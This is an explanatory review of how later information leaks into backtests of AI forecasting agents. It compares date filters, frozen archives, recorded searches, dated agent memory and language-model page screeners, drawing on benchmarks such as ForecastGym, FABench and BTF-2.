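They chose 60 questions that had since been settled, 44 about sports and culture and 16 about other subjects. For each question, they went back to the last date on which they had saved results and repeated two of the original queries, one for current evidence and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen. They ran each query once without a date limit and once with the search service's own filter for pages from before that date. A language model with access to the outcome then marked every result that contained later information and noted the questions for which these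 results nearly stated the answer.

Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from the filtered results and, for comparison, from the results that Tao and colleagues had saved live from Tavily:

| Search results | Results that leak, without and with date filter | Questions with the outcome revealed, without and with date filter | Brier score with date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved live | 3% (no filter needed) | 10% (no filter needed) | 0.224 |
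| Tavily, repeated | 42%, 18% | 87%, 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated | 31%, 27% | 90%, 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, repeated | 32%, 17% | 73%, 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel, repeated | 37%, no usable filter | 90%, no usable filter | – |

The filters of Tavily and Serper removed about half of the leaking results, but one remaining result is enough to reveal an outcome. Exa's filter made almost no difference because it let through all the undated pages. Pages dated after the limit still made up 12% of the filtered results from Serper, which returns Google's results. Parallel's filter can only exclude pages from before a date, but a backtest needs to exclude later ones.

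The leaks were mostly final scores, company earnings and software changelogs. Questions about matches are particularly easy to answer from leaked pages because so many pages report the score, so the high percentages partly reflect the large share of sports and culture questions. The models read only the text that the search services supplied and did not open the pages, which shows that an agent can come across the answer without following a link.

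The results saved live should contain no leaks, but the language model flagged 3% of them as leaks and classified the outcome as revealed for 10% of the questions. According to Tao and colleagues, most of these cases were either outcomes that were already public, such as a film whose review score had passed the threshold in the question, or mistakes, such as flagging an article about an earlier game. The figures for the repeated searches probably include some similar cases, but these cannot explain most of the difference between 10% and 92%.

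Exa's 0.080 and Tavily's 0.137 were significantly better than the 0.224 from live results. Serper's 0.194 was also better, but not significantly, so the improvement may have been due to chance.

All three scores are compared with the score from Tavily's live results. This is a fair comparison for Tavily, because the same service received the same queries before and after the event. For Exa and Serper, some of the difference could come from the service itself. The main part of *ForecastGym* gives an idea of how much, because Gemini forecast the whole set of questions there using each service's live results. Exa and Tavily scored nearly the same, at 0.213 and 0.218, so better legitimate evidence is very unlikely to explain Exa's 0.080. Serper did worse, at 0.255. If its live results were also weaker for the 60 questions, the comparison with Tavily understates how much Serper's leaks helped.

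The leaked scores are implausible when compared with prediction market prices. On the full set of 144 settled questions, the market price at the last saved date scored 0.176, and no model did better using live evidence. With filtered results from Exa, the same Gemini model that had trailed the market appeared to beat it by nearly 0.1. The Exa score covers only 60 questions, and the market may have scored differently on those. But Gemini's live scores on the two sets were close (0.224 and 0.218), which suggests that the 60 questions were not unusually easy.

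The repeated searches also took place within about two months of the forecast dates, since Tao and colleagues started collecting results on 14 September 2026 and their paper came out in November. El Lahib and colleagues found fewer leaks for recent dates, but a few weeks are evidently enough for leaks to appear on questions about widely reported events.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined the date filter of the search engine Brave with three other safeguards against leakage, including a language model that screened the results. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the results that remained. This figure was calculated after the screening, so it does not measure how often Brave's filter fails by itself.

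### The 2024 dispute over "superhuman" forecasting

Unreliable date limits had already led to a public argument two years before these measurements. On 8 September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that the bot was superhuman because it was about as accurate as a crowd of experienced forecasters, and such crowds are mostly superhuman. The accompanying technical report was titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

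The claim rested on a backtest. The bot used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, according to the announcement. It answered 177 Metaculus questions about later events and was right 87.7% of the time (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a later review, reports Brier scores of 0.0999 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd. The bot moved ahead, with 0.0934, only after a statistical adjustment to its probabilities.

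With margins this small, even a few leaked answers could have decided the comparison. To prevent leaks, the researchers relied on the search engine's date limit, according to the technical report. They also added a filter that discarded articles that obviously contained information from after the forecast date.

Paleka and colleagues later described two weaknesses of such a filter. It can miss leaks, and it can make a model look better by removing articles that would have misled it. Suppose an article gave good reasons to expect the wrong outcome, and its publisher later added what really happened. The original might have misled a forecaster at the time, but the filter discards the updated article, so the model never sees the misleading evidence in the backtest.

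The main objection to the date limit came from the LessWrong user habryka. The announcement had mentioned a question about whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, habryka described searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a limit of 1 October 2023. The first result was an article that Google dated to August 2022 but that included updates from 19 April 2024. This was the first search habryka had tried, so the example was not cherry-picked.

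Habryka also looked at the bot's code, which dated an article by first checking its tags for the publication date. In this article, the tags gave the same day in August 2022, so it appeared that the code would accept the article with all its later updates. After a hint from another user, habryka found that the code also checked for tags with the date of the last update, but doubted that websites fill these in reliably. The objection showed that the search could leak later information, but not that leaked articles had influenced any of the 177 forecasts.

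Danny Halawi, whose own forecasting system had also used date-limited news searches, retested the bot on 324 new questions that had all opened after November 2023. The retest used the same code, including the search. The bot had nearly tied with the crowd in the earlier test, but this time it did clearly worse, scoring 0.195 to the crowd's 0.141.

This result casts doubt on the original claim, but it does not isolate the effect of the date limit, because the second test used the same search and leaked pages could have helped the bot there too. Halawi suspected a different leak, through GPT-4o's training data. The model knew that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of October 2023, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Some of the bot's success may therefore have come from this data.

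A few days after the announcement, FutureSearch posted a broader critique, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, on the same forum. FutureSearch reviewed four papers from 2024 that claimed human-level or superhuman accuracy, and called Google's date range unreliable. It also asked whether the FiveThirtyNine bot would still have beaten the crowd if the crowd's probabilities had received the same statistical adjustment as the bot's. At the top of the post, FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, because much of its own work would be obsolete if simple bots could match the best human forecasters. A member of the Metaculus team invited the bot's creators to settle the matter by entering it in Metaculus's live tournament.

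The critics had shown that the search could leak, but nobody had measured how much the leaks contributed to the published scores. Paleka and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that they had no proof that fixing the problems they had found would lower the claimed performance. They argued that the bots could have benefited from unintended shortcuts, and that this possibility was reason enough to distrust the results. The later experiments with gpt-oss-120b and Gemini make it much more plausible that leaks can produce a difference of this size, but they did not involve FiveThirtyNine, so they don't show how much of its 87.7% came from leaked articles.

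The debate about whether AI forecasters match the best humans has since moved to live tests. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI forecasters had probably reached parity, critics objected. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, points out that the comparison uses two-year-old human predictions and that the AI models answered completely different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market prices they received with the questions. Neither objection is about search results that reveal the outcome.

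## Do frozen archives and recorded searches solve the problem?

A search engine's date limit fails because a page with an old date may have changed since. In a frozen archive, researchers store copies of documents, each with its capture or revision date, and the model can search only those copies. A recorded search also saves the list of results that a search service returned while the question was open. Both methods keep later text out of the documents a model reads, but later information can still reach the model through the ranking of an archive's documents or through an agent's own notes. Both methods also leave out some of what a forecaster could have found on the open web.

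### What a capture date guarantees

One of the leaks in the previous section came from an article correctly dated 2016, whose box of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. If a crawler had stored that page on 10 November 2021, the day before the forecast date, the copy could not have mentioned the launch. Everything in a stored copy, including reader comments and price tables, was written on or before the capture date.

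Pages must be captured before the forecast date, not just before the resolution date. FutureSearch describes the pages in its newest test as "crawled before the question resolved". The GDP question has a forecast date of 1 July, so a page stored on 20 July would fit that description and could contain the May figure that the ONS published on 16 July. In a longer account of its method, FutureSearch writes that it captures pages "at the time of prediction", which is what a backtest needs.

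### How four tests fill their archives

FutureSearch collects pages separately for each question. While a question is open, FutureSearch's agents research it on the live web and store what they find, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages. Most are news, but the agents also save datasets, government filings and analysts' reports. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of FutureSearch's test, which had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents and can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score between two forecasters. The agents being tested reach the pages through RetroSearch, a tool that imitates a search engine and a page reader but serves only stored copies.

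FutureSim uses one archive for all its questions, made up of 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources in Common Crawl's news collection. On the first simulated day, 24 December 2025, the agent can read 7.12 million of them. Another 244,000 arrive over the following 88 days. When the agent chooses to end a day, the software moves the next day's articles into a folder the agent can open. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the company that hosts the model.

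Goel and colleagues built this archive after Brave's date filter failed. On the simulated date of 30 January 2026, Brave returned a page dated 9 January that already listed the medallists of the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics in February. A copy stored in January could not have contained those results. But they describe the dates in their archive as publication dates. If the software compares those dates with the simulated day, an article that the crawler reached late could contain updates made after publication, like preview B in the football example. Only updates made before the crawler captured the article could leak this way, so the risk is much smaller than on the live web.

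*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit instead of news. Its archive holds 220,943 posts and 18.1 million comments from 20 forums, written between January 2024 and January 2026. The questions come from the prediction market Polymarket. An agent can search posts, open comment threads and look up what an author wrote before, and these tools return only material created before the forecast date.

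Reddit users can edit a post without changing its creation time, so the reliability of this rule depends on when the text was captured. Ye and colleagues took the data from Pushshift, an archive of public Reddit content, which they say captured it "at posting time". If so, later edits and deletions would not affect the copies, and the creation time would be nearly the same as the capture time.

Hindcast's admission rules cast some doubt on whether its archive excludes information from after the forecast date. Hindcast drops everything with a vote score below 5 and every post with fewer than three comments. A post has no comments when it goes up, so at least the comment counts must come from a later capture. If Pushshift saved the text again then, the archive also contains any edits made before that capture. Even if the text is the original, the vote scores and comment counts affect which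 posts an agent can find, and readers may have voted for a prediction after it came true. The risk is greatest for posts from the last days before the forecast date. Comparing the forecast date with when Pushshift stored each record, including its counts, would resolve the doubt.

FABench uses capture dates. Its archive for 1 July 2026 contains about 20.1 million English news pages that Common Crawl captured from September 2025 onwards. Wang and colleagues added 684 Wikipedia articles for background, each in its last revision before the forecast date. Researchers can recover these old revisions at any time.

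The choice of those 684 articles could itself leak information about outcomes. Wang and colleagues listed the articles when they wrote the questions, based on the people and topics mentioned in the questions and their sources, and they acknowledge that some questions were written with knowledge of the outcome. For example, the inclusion of a politician's page in such a small set might hint at a later appointment, even though the old revision of the page can't mention it. The effect is probably small because agents search the archive and never see the list.

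| Test | What it stores | How it ranks documents | What it mostly lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | 15 million web documents, collected per question | Live Google search, limited to stored pages | Pages the collecting agents did not find |
| FutureSim | 7.36 million news articles | Keywords and an embedding model from mid-2025 | Social media and other sources outside the news |
| Hindcast | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | An embedding model from 2025 | Topics that Reddit rarely discusses |
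| FABench | 20.1 million news captures and 684 Wikipedia revisions | BM25 keyword search | Company, regulator and agency pages |

### Keeping the ranking in the past

BTF-2 uses archived pages but orders them by current search results. RetroSearch sends the agent's query to the live version of Google on the day of the test and drops every result outside the archive. Wang and colleagues object that later events can make a page prominent and move it to the top of the results, a leak that RetroSearch's developers acknowledge is possible. The same query can also return different results in different runs. If Google has stopped listing a page, an agent may be unable to find it even though the archive has a copy.

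FABench avoids both problems with the BM25 search described earlier, which counts words only in documents from before the forecast date. The counts matter more than one might expect. In its simplest form, the weight of a word in such a search is

ln(*N*/*n*)

where *N* is the number of documents and *n* the number that contain the word. In an archive of 20 million articles, a name that appears in ten of them has a weight of about 14.5. If later articles raised that to 10,000, the weight would fall to about 7.6. With fixed counts, the same query always returns the same list.

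Like Forecast-Dojo, FutureSim combines keywords with an embedding model, a program that compares texts as lists of numbers. If the model's training data covered an event, it may connect words that nobody would have connected before it happened. Goel and colleagues therefore chose Qwen3 Embedding 8B, which finished training in mid-2025, about half a year before the first simulated day. Hindcast uses a smaller model from the same family. This solution gets harder for older forecast dates because they require an older embedding model.

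A simple ranking method may miss good evidence, and ForecastGym offers a rough measure of the effect. Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the search results they had saved for each question up to the time of the forecast. When the model read all of them, its last forecasts scored 0.227. When it had to write up to three queries and read only what BM25 found, its last forecasts scored 0.249, about the same as always answering 0.5.

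The difference between these two conditions was not statistically significant. BM25 did significantly worse than the standard setup (0.218), in which the model reads the newest results and keeps notes, but those setups differ in more than the search method. The experiment also covers only one model and a small collection for each question, so it provides little evidence of how much BM25 misses among 20 million articles.

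### Recording the search itself

Instead of reconstructing an old ranking, researchers can run the search on the day and keep the results. ForecastGym does this in five steps:

1. Tao and colleagues select open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi that close within 14 days. They skip those that close within 48 hours or whose market price is below 10% or above 90%.
2. Every two days, a language model writes up to four queries per question. They ask for the source that will settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome may fail.
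3. The software sends these queries to Serper, Tavily, Exa and Parallel. If a service's results leave a gap, it gets up to two more queries.
4. The software stores every result with its service, query and retrieval time. Collection stops at the deadline, the start of the event or the settlement of the question, whichever comes first. If a collection fails, the record shows a gap, and nobody fills it in later.
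5. Once the outcome is known, a forecasting model reads the stored results from one service in order and gives a probability for each collection date. It has no access to live search.

The first batch contains 131,542 results. Before showing them to a model, Tao and colleagues merge near-duplicates and hide results that give the question's own market price, which the model could copy.

In the formula for an ordinary backtest, the search runs on today's web and a filter then removes documents with later dates. A recorded search needs no such filter to keep out later text:

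*E* = *S*ₖ(*Q*, *Wₜ*) ⊆ *Wₜ*

Here *Wₜ* is everything on the web up to time *t*, and *S*ₖ(*Q*, *Wₜ*) is what service *k* returns for the queries *Q* at that time. All the results existed at *t*, whatever dates the pages carry. The service also selected and ranked them at *t*, so later events could not have influenced which results it returned or their order. An archive of pages cannot preserve this selection and ranking, because someone has to search the archive later with another tool.

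For the same question on the same day, about four in five pages appeared in only one of the four search services' results. Switching the service changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference among the four models in the main comparison when they read the same results. A backtest with a substitute search tool may therefore misjudge an agent that will use Tavily or Exa in practice, even if every page in the backtest is genuine.

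Recorded searches contain results only for the queries that were run. If a new agent searches for something else, the software can look through the saved results but cannot reproduce what Exa would have returned in September. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that testing a new way of writing queries requires a new live collection.

A replay gives an agent no credit for better ideas about what to search for, which are much of what separates good forecasters from bad ones. Tao and colleagues looked at the cases where the models trailed the market most clearly, and they attribute nearly three times as much of that gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. Often another service had returned the missing fact, or the model that planned the queries had not planned a search for it.

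### An agent's memory needs dates too

Many agents keep notes or reuse earlier searches. If they work through a backtest in arbitrary order, this saved material can leak later events into questions with earlier forecast dates. Suppose an agent has finished a question about who would become Nepal's prime minister in March 2026 and noted that it was Balendra Shah. Its next question is about Nepalese politics, with a forecast date in January 2026. Every article it retrieves passes the date filter, but the agent already knows the new prime minister from its notes.

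Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, measured this kind of leak in document search. The system had to find the tables and passages needed for each request, and most requests were about company finances or Wikipedia topics. The researchers arranged the requests in a sequence and had the system save its top 50 results for each. For a new request, the system looked up to 32 similar requests and moved their saved results higher in the ranking.

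The researchers ran every request with two versions of this memory. The past-only version contained requests from earlier in the sequence, and the future-admitting version also contained later ones. Both used the same documents, index and ranking rule, and could consult the same number of saved requests. The researchers measured recall, the percentage of relevant documents that appeared among the first 100 results.

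| What the memory stores | Past-only memory compared with no memory | Future-admitting compared with past-only |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier search results | 6.6 to 14.4 points worse | 2.6 to 5.2 points better |
| Documents known to be relevant | 4.7 to 19.0 points better | 4.1 to 9.6 points better |
| Earlier search results, requests in real date order | 4.6 points worse | 2.7 points better |

The ranges in the top two rows cover twelve combinations of document collection, search method and order of requests. Future-admitting memory did better in all twelve, although the documents were identical.

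The top row shows how such a leak can mislead a developer. Reusing earlier search results made the system worse, but access to later requests hid 33% to 48% of the damage. The memory in the second row, which simulates users who click on exactly the right documents, did help, but the leak exaggerated the benefit. Even a small leak mattered when related requests followed one another, as admitting only the next ten raised recall by 0.65 to 1.36 points.

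These numbers do not apply directly to forecasting, because the system was looking for documents and its memory contained no outcomes of events. A forecasting agent's notes can contain the outcome itself, so the effect on a Brier score could be much larger.

The remedy is to date each note by the newest information in it. Zhou and colleagues put the condition like this, in slightly simpler symbols:

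max date(*e*) < date(*q*)

The maximum runs over every piece of information *e* that contributed to the note, and *q* is the question the agent is working on. A summary based on searches from 3, 8 and 12 March therefore can't be used for a forecast on 10 March, even though two of the three searches are earlier. The memory file's creation date doesn't show whether it is safe to use, since a file built today is fine if it contains only old entries. After a leak, Zhou and colleagues recommend rebuilding the memory from the original log, because deleting individual entries leaves behind any summaries that drew on them.

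FutureSim avoids the problem by only moving forward in time. Its agents keep notes for the whole simulation and learn the outcomes of earlier questions, but each outcome appears in their files only after the simulated date has passed the question's resolution date. ForecastGym passes notes only from one collection date to the next.

### What the archives miss

FABench is a good test of how much an archive costs in coverage, because Wang and colleagues ran the same questions with the archive, with a live web search whose pages a language model screens for later information, and with both. They report a Brier Index:

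Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher is better on this scale. Always answering 0.5 gives 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
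| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

For GPT-6 Astra, the archive alone improved the Brier score from about 0.209 to 0.180, and both sources together improved it to 0.173. On average across models, the archive provided nearly four fifths of the improvement from both sources. Pages captured before the forecast date cannot contain the outcome, so most of the benefit of searching here came from legitimate evidence. This result is more encouraging than the gpt-oss-120b experiment in the previous section, where leak-free pages hardly helped.

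The archive did not help as reliably in an earlier run with a forecast date of 1 March 2026 and fewer searches per question. It lowered the scores of two of three models on 232 questions written for that date, but raised the scores of all three by 0.5 to 2.3 points on 300 questions from Polymarket.

In the July test, all eight models scored slightly higher with the screened web than with the archive, by 0.9 points on average over the questions they all answered. Part of this lead may come from leaks that the screening missed, and part from pages the archive doesn't have. The scores don't show how much each contributes, but their combined effect appears modest.

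The archive's narrower coverage seems to explain at least some of the web's advantage. On technology questions, the average improvement over no search was 3.5 points with the archive and 6.9 with the web. On health questions it was 2.3 and 6.2, and on culture questions 1.7 and 6.0. Many of these questions are about whether a product launch, drug approval or film release will happen as planned, and the best evidence is often on the website of a company or regulator. On finance and economics questions, which the news covers closely, the archive did slightly better than the web. These groups of questions are small, and only the difference for health was statistically significant.

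Missing evidence can even improve a forecast. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September, which it did not. No model put the chance above 40% when it had only the archive, but four models put it between 50% and 75% when they had only the web. Two of these four cited a possible launch window that had circulated on social media, and gave it more weight than the programme head's newer statement that the launch would come at the end of the year or later.

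Hindcast shows how much depends on the kind of archive. Access to Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. To see where the archive helped, Ye and colleagues counted the questions that a model got wrong without it and right with it, and subtracted those where the opposite happened. The table adds up the results for the eight models with detailed records:

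| Topic | Forecasts corrected minus forecasts spoiled |
|---|---|
| Sports | +16 |
| Awards | +12 |
| Trading and commodities | +7 |
| Crypto | −3 |
| Technology and AI | −5 |
| Elections and politics | −7 |
| Social and celebrity | −7 |
| Other | −10 |
| Entertainment | −31 |

Reddit users discuss matches and awards in concrete detail before they happen. But nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually answered "no". Models with the archive found fans' excitement about the song and took it as evidence for "yes".

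The counts show only whether a forecast was above or below 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, 91 forecasts went from right to wrong and 64 from wrong to right, yet its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because it was less confident when it was wrong. The eight models also answered the same questions, so a few unusual songs could account for much of the entertainment result.

The selection of questions favours the archive. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which a language model had found strong support on Reddit for the side that won, then balanced the outcomes and topics, which left 216 markets. Wang and colleagues criticise this method for favouring questions that the archive already answers. The improvement on eight of nine models therefore shows what Reddit can contribute when it contains good evidence, but not how often it does. The selection also makes the entertainment result more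 striking, because the archive misled models there even though a model had found strong support in it for the winning side.

Archives may also lack the newest information. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 named the correct outcome for 24.8% of the questions when new articles arrived each day, but for 17.9% when the archive stayed as it was on the first day. Its forecasts on the Nepalese election moved in the same direction as Polymarket's prices but lagged behind them. Goel and colleagues attribute the lag to the archive, which is less current than what traders read and has no social media posts.

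### Planning ahead and expiry

FutureSearch's archives and ForecastGym's recordings require someone to pick the questions and start collecting while the outcomes are still open. Collecting can be cheap (ForecastGym's two weeks of searches cost about $130), but nobody can go back for a question that seemed unimportant at the time. FABench uses Common Crawl, which collects news regardless of what questions researchers later ask. Wang and colleagues can therefore choose a past date that the archive covers and write questions for it afterwards, though the coverage is narrower, as described above.

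Freezing an archive does not stop newer models from learning about the events in its questions during training. According to *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, BTF-2 is safe for models with a training cutoff before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, showed signs of leakage, so FutureSearch cannot evaluate it on these questions. FutureSearch says the public BTF-2 dataset includes the outcome of every question and an explanation of how it resolved. This adds to the risk of leakage, because a later model could be trained on a single file that contains all the answers.

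FutureSearch responds by building new sets. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* lists 1,907 questions for the third edition, and FutureSearch's results page now gives 2,386, with agents tested between June and August 2026. ForecastGym is stricter and counts a model's results only on questions that opened after the model's release. This protects against inaccurate training cutoffs, but every new model has to wait for a new batch of questions, much as in a live test. The old recordings remain useful for comparing older models or different ways of keeping notes.

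Ye and colleagues argue that Hindcast stays ahead of new models because more markets keep resolving against the same frozen archive. But the archive ends on 31 January 2026. A model whose training data runs to June would need forecast dates after June, when the newest Reddit post in the archive would be five months old. Without newer posts, the test becomes less realistic with each generation of models. FutureSim's current questions have the same problem, since they all resolved by 28 March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to April.

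## Can a language model screen out later information page by page?

A frozen archive contains only what someone collected, so some researchers use the live web instead and have a second language model check each result for later information before the forecasting agent reads it.

They use a model because a date filter checks only a page's date, not its text. In the Yahoo Finance price table described earlier, a model can detect a row from after the forecast date, even though the page has an old date.

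Ideally, the filter would keep a page only if the same text was online on the forecast date. Nobody can verify this for most live pages, so the model checks the text for signs of later information. It sometimes misses a leak, and it sometimes over-blocks, meaning it removes a page that a forecaster could have read at the time.

### The two rules of Agentic Time Machine

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, by Chai, Zheng and colleagues, describes a filter that receives the question, its forecast date and its correct answer. It removes an item if either of two rules applies:

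1. The text states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date.
2. The text carries a date after the forecast date, whatever its content. This can be a publication date, an update or the date of an event on the page.

One question, dated 17 January 2026, was about a football match between Coventry and Leicester. The filter removed a search result titled "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" under the first rule and a post-match interview from 19 January under the second. Its instructions are to keep background, previews and speculation. It also keeps pages without a clear date, unless they reveal the answer.

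The filter applies these rules twice. When the agent searches, a fast and cheap model, Kimi-K2.5, checks the title and snippet of each result and silently drops those that fail. When the agent opens a page, the stronger GPT-5.2 checks up to about 12,000 characters of it. Both checks are necessary because a page can reveal the outcome or have a late date even when its title and snippet show neither.

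If a page fails the second check, the agent receives a notice that access is restricted. The notice itself can be a hint. FABench avoids this by using a uniform error message.

### How far scores fell

Chai and colleagues tested the filter on 61 resolved questions from FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark that publishes its old questions. Five models answered them three times with unrestricted web access and three times with the filter. The table also gives their scores without any search, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better:

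| Model | No search | Filtered web | Unrestricted web | Fall caused by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.4 | 35.0 | 69.1 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 64.4 | 31.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.8 | 30.9 | 67.5 | 36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.1 | 27.1 | 60.6 | 33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 25.0 |

The fall of 25 to 37 points measures how much these models gained from looking up answers on an open web. It does not measure how badly an ordinary date filter fails, because the unrestricted searches had no date limit. The scoring also magnifies the fall, because 40% of the total score comes from open-ended and numerical questions, such as a share price on a given day. These are nearly impossible to answer exactly in advance but trivial to look up afterwards. Scores on them fell by 30 to 50 points, compared with 10 to 28 points on questions with only a few possible answers.

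Some of the fall may also come from over-blocking, where the filter removes good evidence along with the leaks. The agent still scored 13 to 25 points higher with the filtered web than with no search, so plenty of useful material got through, though some of this gain could come from leaks that the filter missed.

In *OracleProto*, Ma and colleagues tested four models on 300 multiple-choice questions without search, with date-limited search, and with date-limited search plus a content filter. Both search conditions used the same saved results, so changes to the web could not affect the comparison. The models scored 41 to 45 without search, 72 to 73 with the date limit alone, and 56 to 61 with the filter added.

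The content filter therefore lowered scores by a further 13 to 16 points. Even the smallest drop was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the project's main test. Ma and colleagues caution that leakage does not explain the whole drop, because their filter also removes legitimate evidence.

Chai and colleagues tested whether filtered backtests predict live performance by comparing 11 filtered runs with the same methods' live FutureX scores from one week in May 2026. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But the 11 runs cover only five methods, four of which use GPT-5.4, so they are weak evidence about how well the filter works for other models. The correlation would also stay high if missed leaks raised every method's score by about the same amount.

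### What the filter catches, misses and wrongly blocks

To count the filter's errors, Chai and colleagues took 150 search outputs and 150 opened pages from one run with GPT-5.4. The labellers decided which ones the filter should have blocked, without knowing what it had done:

| | Search outputs | Opened pages |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks blocked | 24 | 41 |
| Leaks missed | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless items blocked | 4 | 14 |
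| Harmless items kept | 120 | 95 |

The filter caught all 41 leaks on full pages, but with a sample this small the true miss rate could be about 7%. A quarter of the pages it blocked were harmless. Ma and colleagues point out that the paper does not say who did the labelling.

One of the 61 questions asked for the highest price of Apple shares on 23 January 2026, which was $249.41. With unrestricted access, GPT-5.4 gave that figure in all three runs. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. In the second filtered run, the filter dropped four of ten search results and blocked two of the three price pages the agent tried to open. The third page, from Nasdaq, ended with the 22 January high of $251.00. The filter worked as intended here, because the agent had to estimate the next day's price from that high instead of looking it up.

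The language model filter failed on a question about which film would top Box Office Mojo's weekly chart on 19 March 2026. Google returned a result with a publication date in April 2019, but its snippet listed the box office for 13 to 15 March 2026, with *Hoppers* first. An agent that reads the snippet can copy the title and stop searching. Either of the filter's rules should have excluded the result, but the filter missed the 2026 date and also failed to identify the answer, which required connecting the weekly chart to the previous weekend's box office.

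The filter made the opposite error on a question about whether *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. *Variety* published its final predictions two days before the announcement and included the film. The filter blocked the article because the prediction strongly implied the correct answer, although any forecaster could have read it at the time. The agent found similar predictions elsewhere, so it needed extra searches but lost little information.

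Chai and colleagues would rather block a harmless page than miss a leak, because a missed leak can end the forecasting task at once, while an agent can usually replace a wrongly blocked page. That is reasonable if harmless pages are blocked at random, but the *Variety* article was not.

### Why it matters whether the filter knows the answer

The filter blocked *Variety*'s prediction because it was right. If the magazine had left *Bugonia* off its list, the article would not have implied the correct answer and would probably have passed. A filter with access to the answer can therefore remove accurate forecasts and leave inaccurate ones.

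Suppose ten critics publish predictions before the nominations. Seven expect a film to be nominated and three do not. A filter then blocks three predictions that match the outcome. If the academy nominates the film, the agent reads four predictions in favour and three against. If it does not, the agent reads seven in favour and none against. The critics wrote the same ten articles in both cases, but which ones the agent reads depends on an event that had not yet happened.

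In this example, the filter pushes the agent away from the truth both times, so the backtest makes the agent look worse than it is. The filter could also make an agent look better than it is, if the agent learned to notice when restricted pages are mostly on one side of a question and to guess the outcome from that.

Giving the filter the answer to the test question helps it catch some leaks. With the answer, an undated page that names the winner of an election is easy to recognise as a leak. Without it, the model has to infer from the page alone whether it reports a result or predicts one. Researchers who withhold the answer must therefore decide what to do with pages whose timing is unclear.

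### FABench's reviewer

Wang and colleagues withhold such pages. Their reviewer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the forecast date and the page's address, title, date and text, but neither the question nor the answer. It works in three steps:

1. It marks navigation menus, advertisements, recommended articles and live widgets for removal. Otherwise, a new headline in a side box could disqualify an old article.
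2. It judges whether the remaining text was public before the forecast date. If this is unclear, it can run two web searches and read three other pages, none of which the agent sees.
3. It classifies the page as consistent with the forecast date, as containing later information, or as impossible to date. Only pages in the first group reach the agent.

If the article itself contains a passage from after the cutoff date, the reviewer withholds the whole page, because the surrounding text could still hint at what the passage said even if it were removed. Predictions and plans pass if they were public before the cutoff. The *Variety* article would pass, and so would an equally old article that predicted the opposite.

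Another question from the Agentic Time Machine test shows why Wang and colleagues withhold undated pages. The question was about the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 23 January 2026, which was 53,846.87. The filter let through an undated LinkedIn post with a different day's value, 54,110.5. GPT-5.4 searched for that number again, found the same post and gave the number as its answer. Although the post didn't reveal the outcome, it misled the agent because nothing on it showed which day the value was from.

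Across FABench's runs with screened web search, the reviewer completed 302,561 reviews and withheld 16.0% of the pages as containing later information. A page counts each time a search returns it, so these figures include repeats. The share ranged from 13.1% to 20.5% depending on which model was searching. All the project's reviews together cost about $1,200.

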